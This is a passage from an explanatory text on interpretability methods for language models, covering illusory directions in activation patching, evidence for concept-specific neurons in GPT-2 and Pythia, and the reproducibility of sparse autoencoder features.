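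Now take v = (0, 1, 1)/√2, a blend of neurons 2 and 3. The value of v · h is 1/√2 for the sports sentence and −1/√2 for the other. Patching from the other sentence into the sports sentence therefore adds −√2 × v = (0, −1, −1) to h.

| Run | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports sentence | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Other sentence | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Sports sentence, patched along neuron 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
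| Sports sentence, patched along neuron 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sports sentence, patched along neuron 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sports sentence, patched along the blend | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Patching the blend has the same effect on the output as patching neuron 1. A researcher who saw only the outputs would call the blend a sports direction, although the patch leaves neuron 1 at its value for sport. The patch instead uses the difference in neuron 2 to activate neuron 3, which never happens on a real input. In this example, the researcher would get the right answer by patching each neuron separately.

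Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model must complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone. The correct answer is Mary, the name that has occurred only once. Earlier work had shown that the model uses the order of the two names and identified the attention heads involved. The researchers used gradient descent to find directions that change the answer when patched between prompts with the names in different orders. They searched the hidden state after layer 8, which is part of the known mechanism, and the feed-forward neurons of layer 8, which are outside it.

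| What the researchers exchanged | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|
| All feed-forward neurons in layer 8 | 0.0% |
| The direction found among them | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 0.2% |
| The whole hidden state after layer 8 | 54.8% |
| The direction found in it | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 63.1% |

The disconnected part cannot affect the output by itself, so removing it should make little difference to a direction that the model uses. Most of the effect survives this removal in the hidden state, but almost none does in the feed-forward neurons. The feed-forward effect was only 4.2% to begin with, so the experiment is better evidence that the illusion can occur in a trained model than that it is strong. A single direction flipped more predictions than the complete exchange in both places, so this result is not a reliable sign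 of the illusion.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disputed the interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Geiger is also an author of the original paper. The reply argues that the technical definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers explanations most people would consider correct. It attributes the illusions found in practice to how the researchers trained and evaluated their directions.

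The objection to the definition has some merit. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 feed-forward neurons in each layer and compresses their activations to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected from the layer's output. Almost any direction will lie partly in those dimensions, including directions the model uses. It is therefore more informative to test whether the effect survives without the disconnected part than to check whether that part exists. Makelov and colleagues themselves accept that patching directions can work, and consider it safer in the hidden state. They found the illusion strongest when the search overfitted a small dataset.

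This criticism applies less to the negation direction from the translation study than to a direction found by gradient descent, because the researchers averaged real differences between activations and did not optimise the direction to change the output. They did choose the layer and the single autoencoder features by their effect on translations, but they tested both on new sentences.

### The case for single neurons

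Some concepts seem to have their own neurons, at least in feed-forward layers. Sparse probing tests this by limiting a probe to a small number of neurons, k. If accuracy is high at k = 1 and hardly rises with more neurons, one neuron carries most of the information that a linear probe can find. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to more than 100 concepts in seven Pythia models. Many concepts needed combinations of neurons in early layers, while middle layers had apparently dedicated neurons for broader properties of the context, such as whether the text is in French. Larger models represented concepts with fewer neurons on average, although the pattern varied between concepts.

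Such a neuron could be an accident of one training run. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared neuron activations over 100 million tokens in five GPT-2 models trained from different random starting values. Only 1% to 5% of neurons had close counterparts in the other models, and most of these had a clear interpretation. A neuron that reappears after retraining is a better candidate for a concept label than one that does not.

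Autoencoder features can also be hard to reproduce. Korznikov and colleagues cite research in which autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting values learned different features. The percentages for neurons and features are not comparable, because the neuron experiment retrains the whole language model and the feature experiment retrains only the autoencoder. Still, a feature can depend partly on chance in the autoencoder's training, whereas a neuron is a fixed part of the model under study.

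Direct comparisons have not always favoured learned directions. A 2023 thesis on GPT-2 found that feed-forward neurons were the best basis for simple linguistic concepts, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* argues that a researcher can trace a model's behaviour to relatively few neurons without an autoencoder. Cunningham and colleagues, however, found autoencoder features easier to interpret than neurons or random directions. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, note that earlier claims for autoencoders did not quantitatively compare how concepts activate autoencoder features and the original model's neurons.

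The arguments for single neurons mostly concern feed-forward neurons in decoders. BERT's feed-forward neurons have the same kind of special axes, so some of them may well be dedicated to one concept, as some are in Pythia. The coordinates of BERT's final CLS vector are not special in this way, so a contrast direction from matched sentences is a more promising place to look for sport or negation than any one of the vector's 768 neurons, provided the direction also works on a corpus not used to find it.
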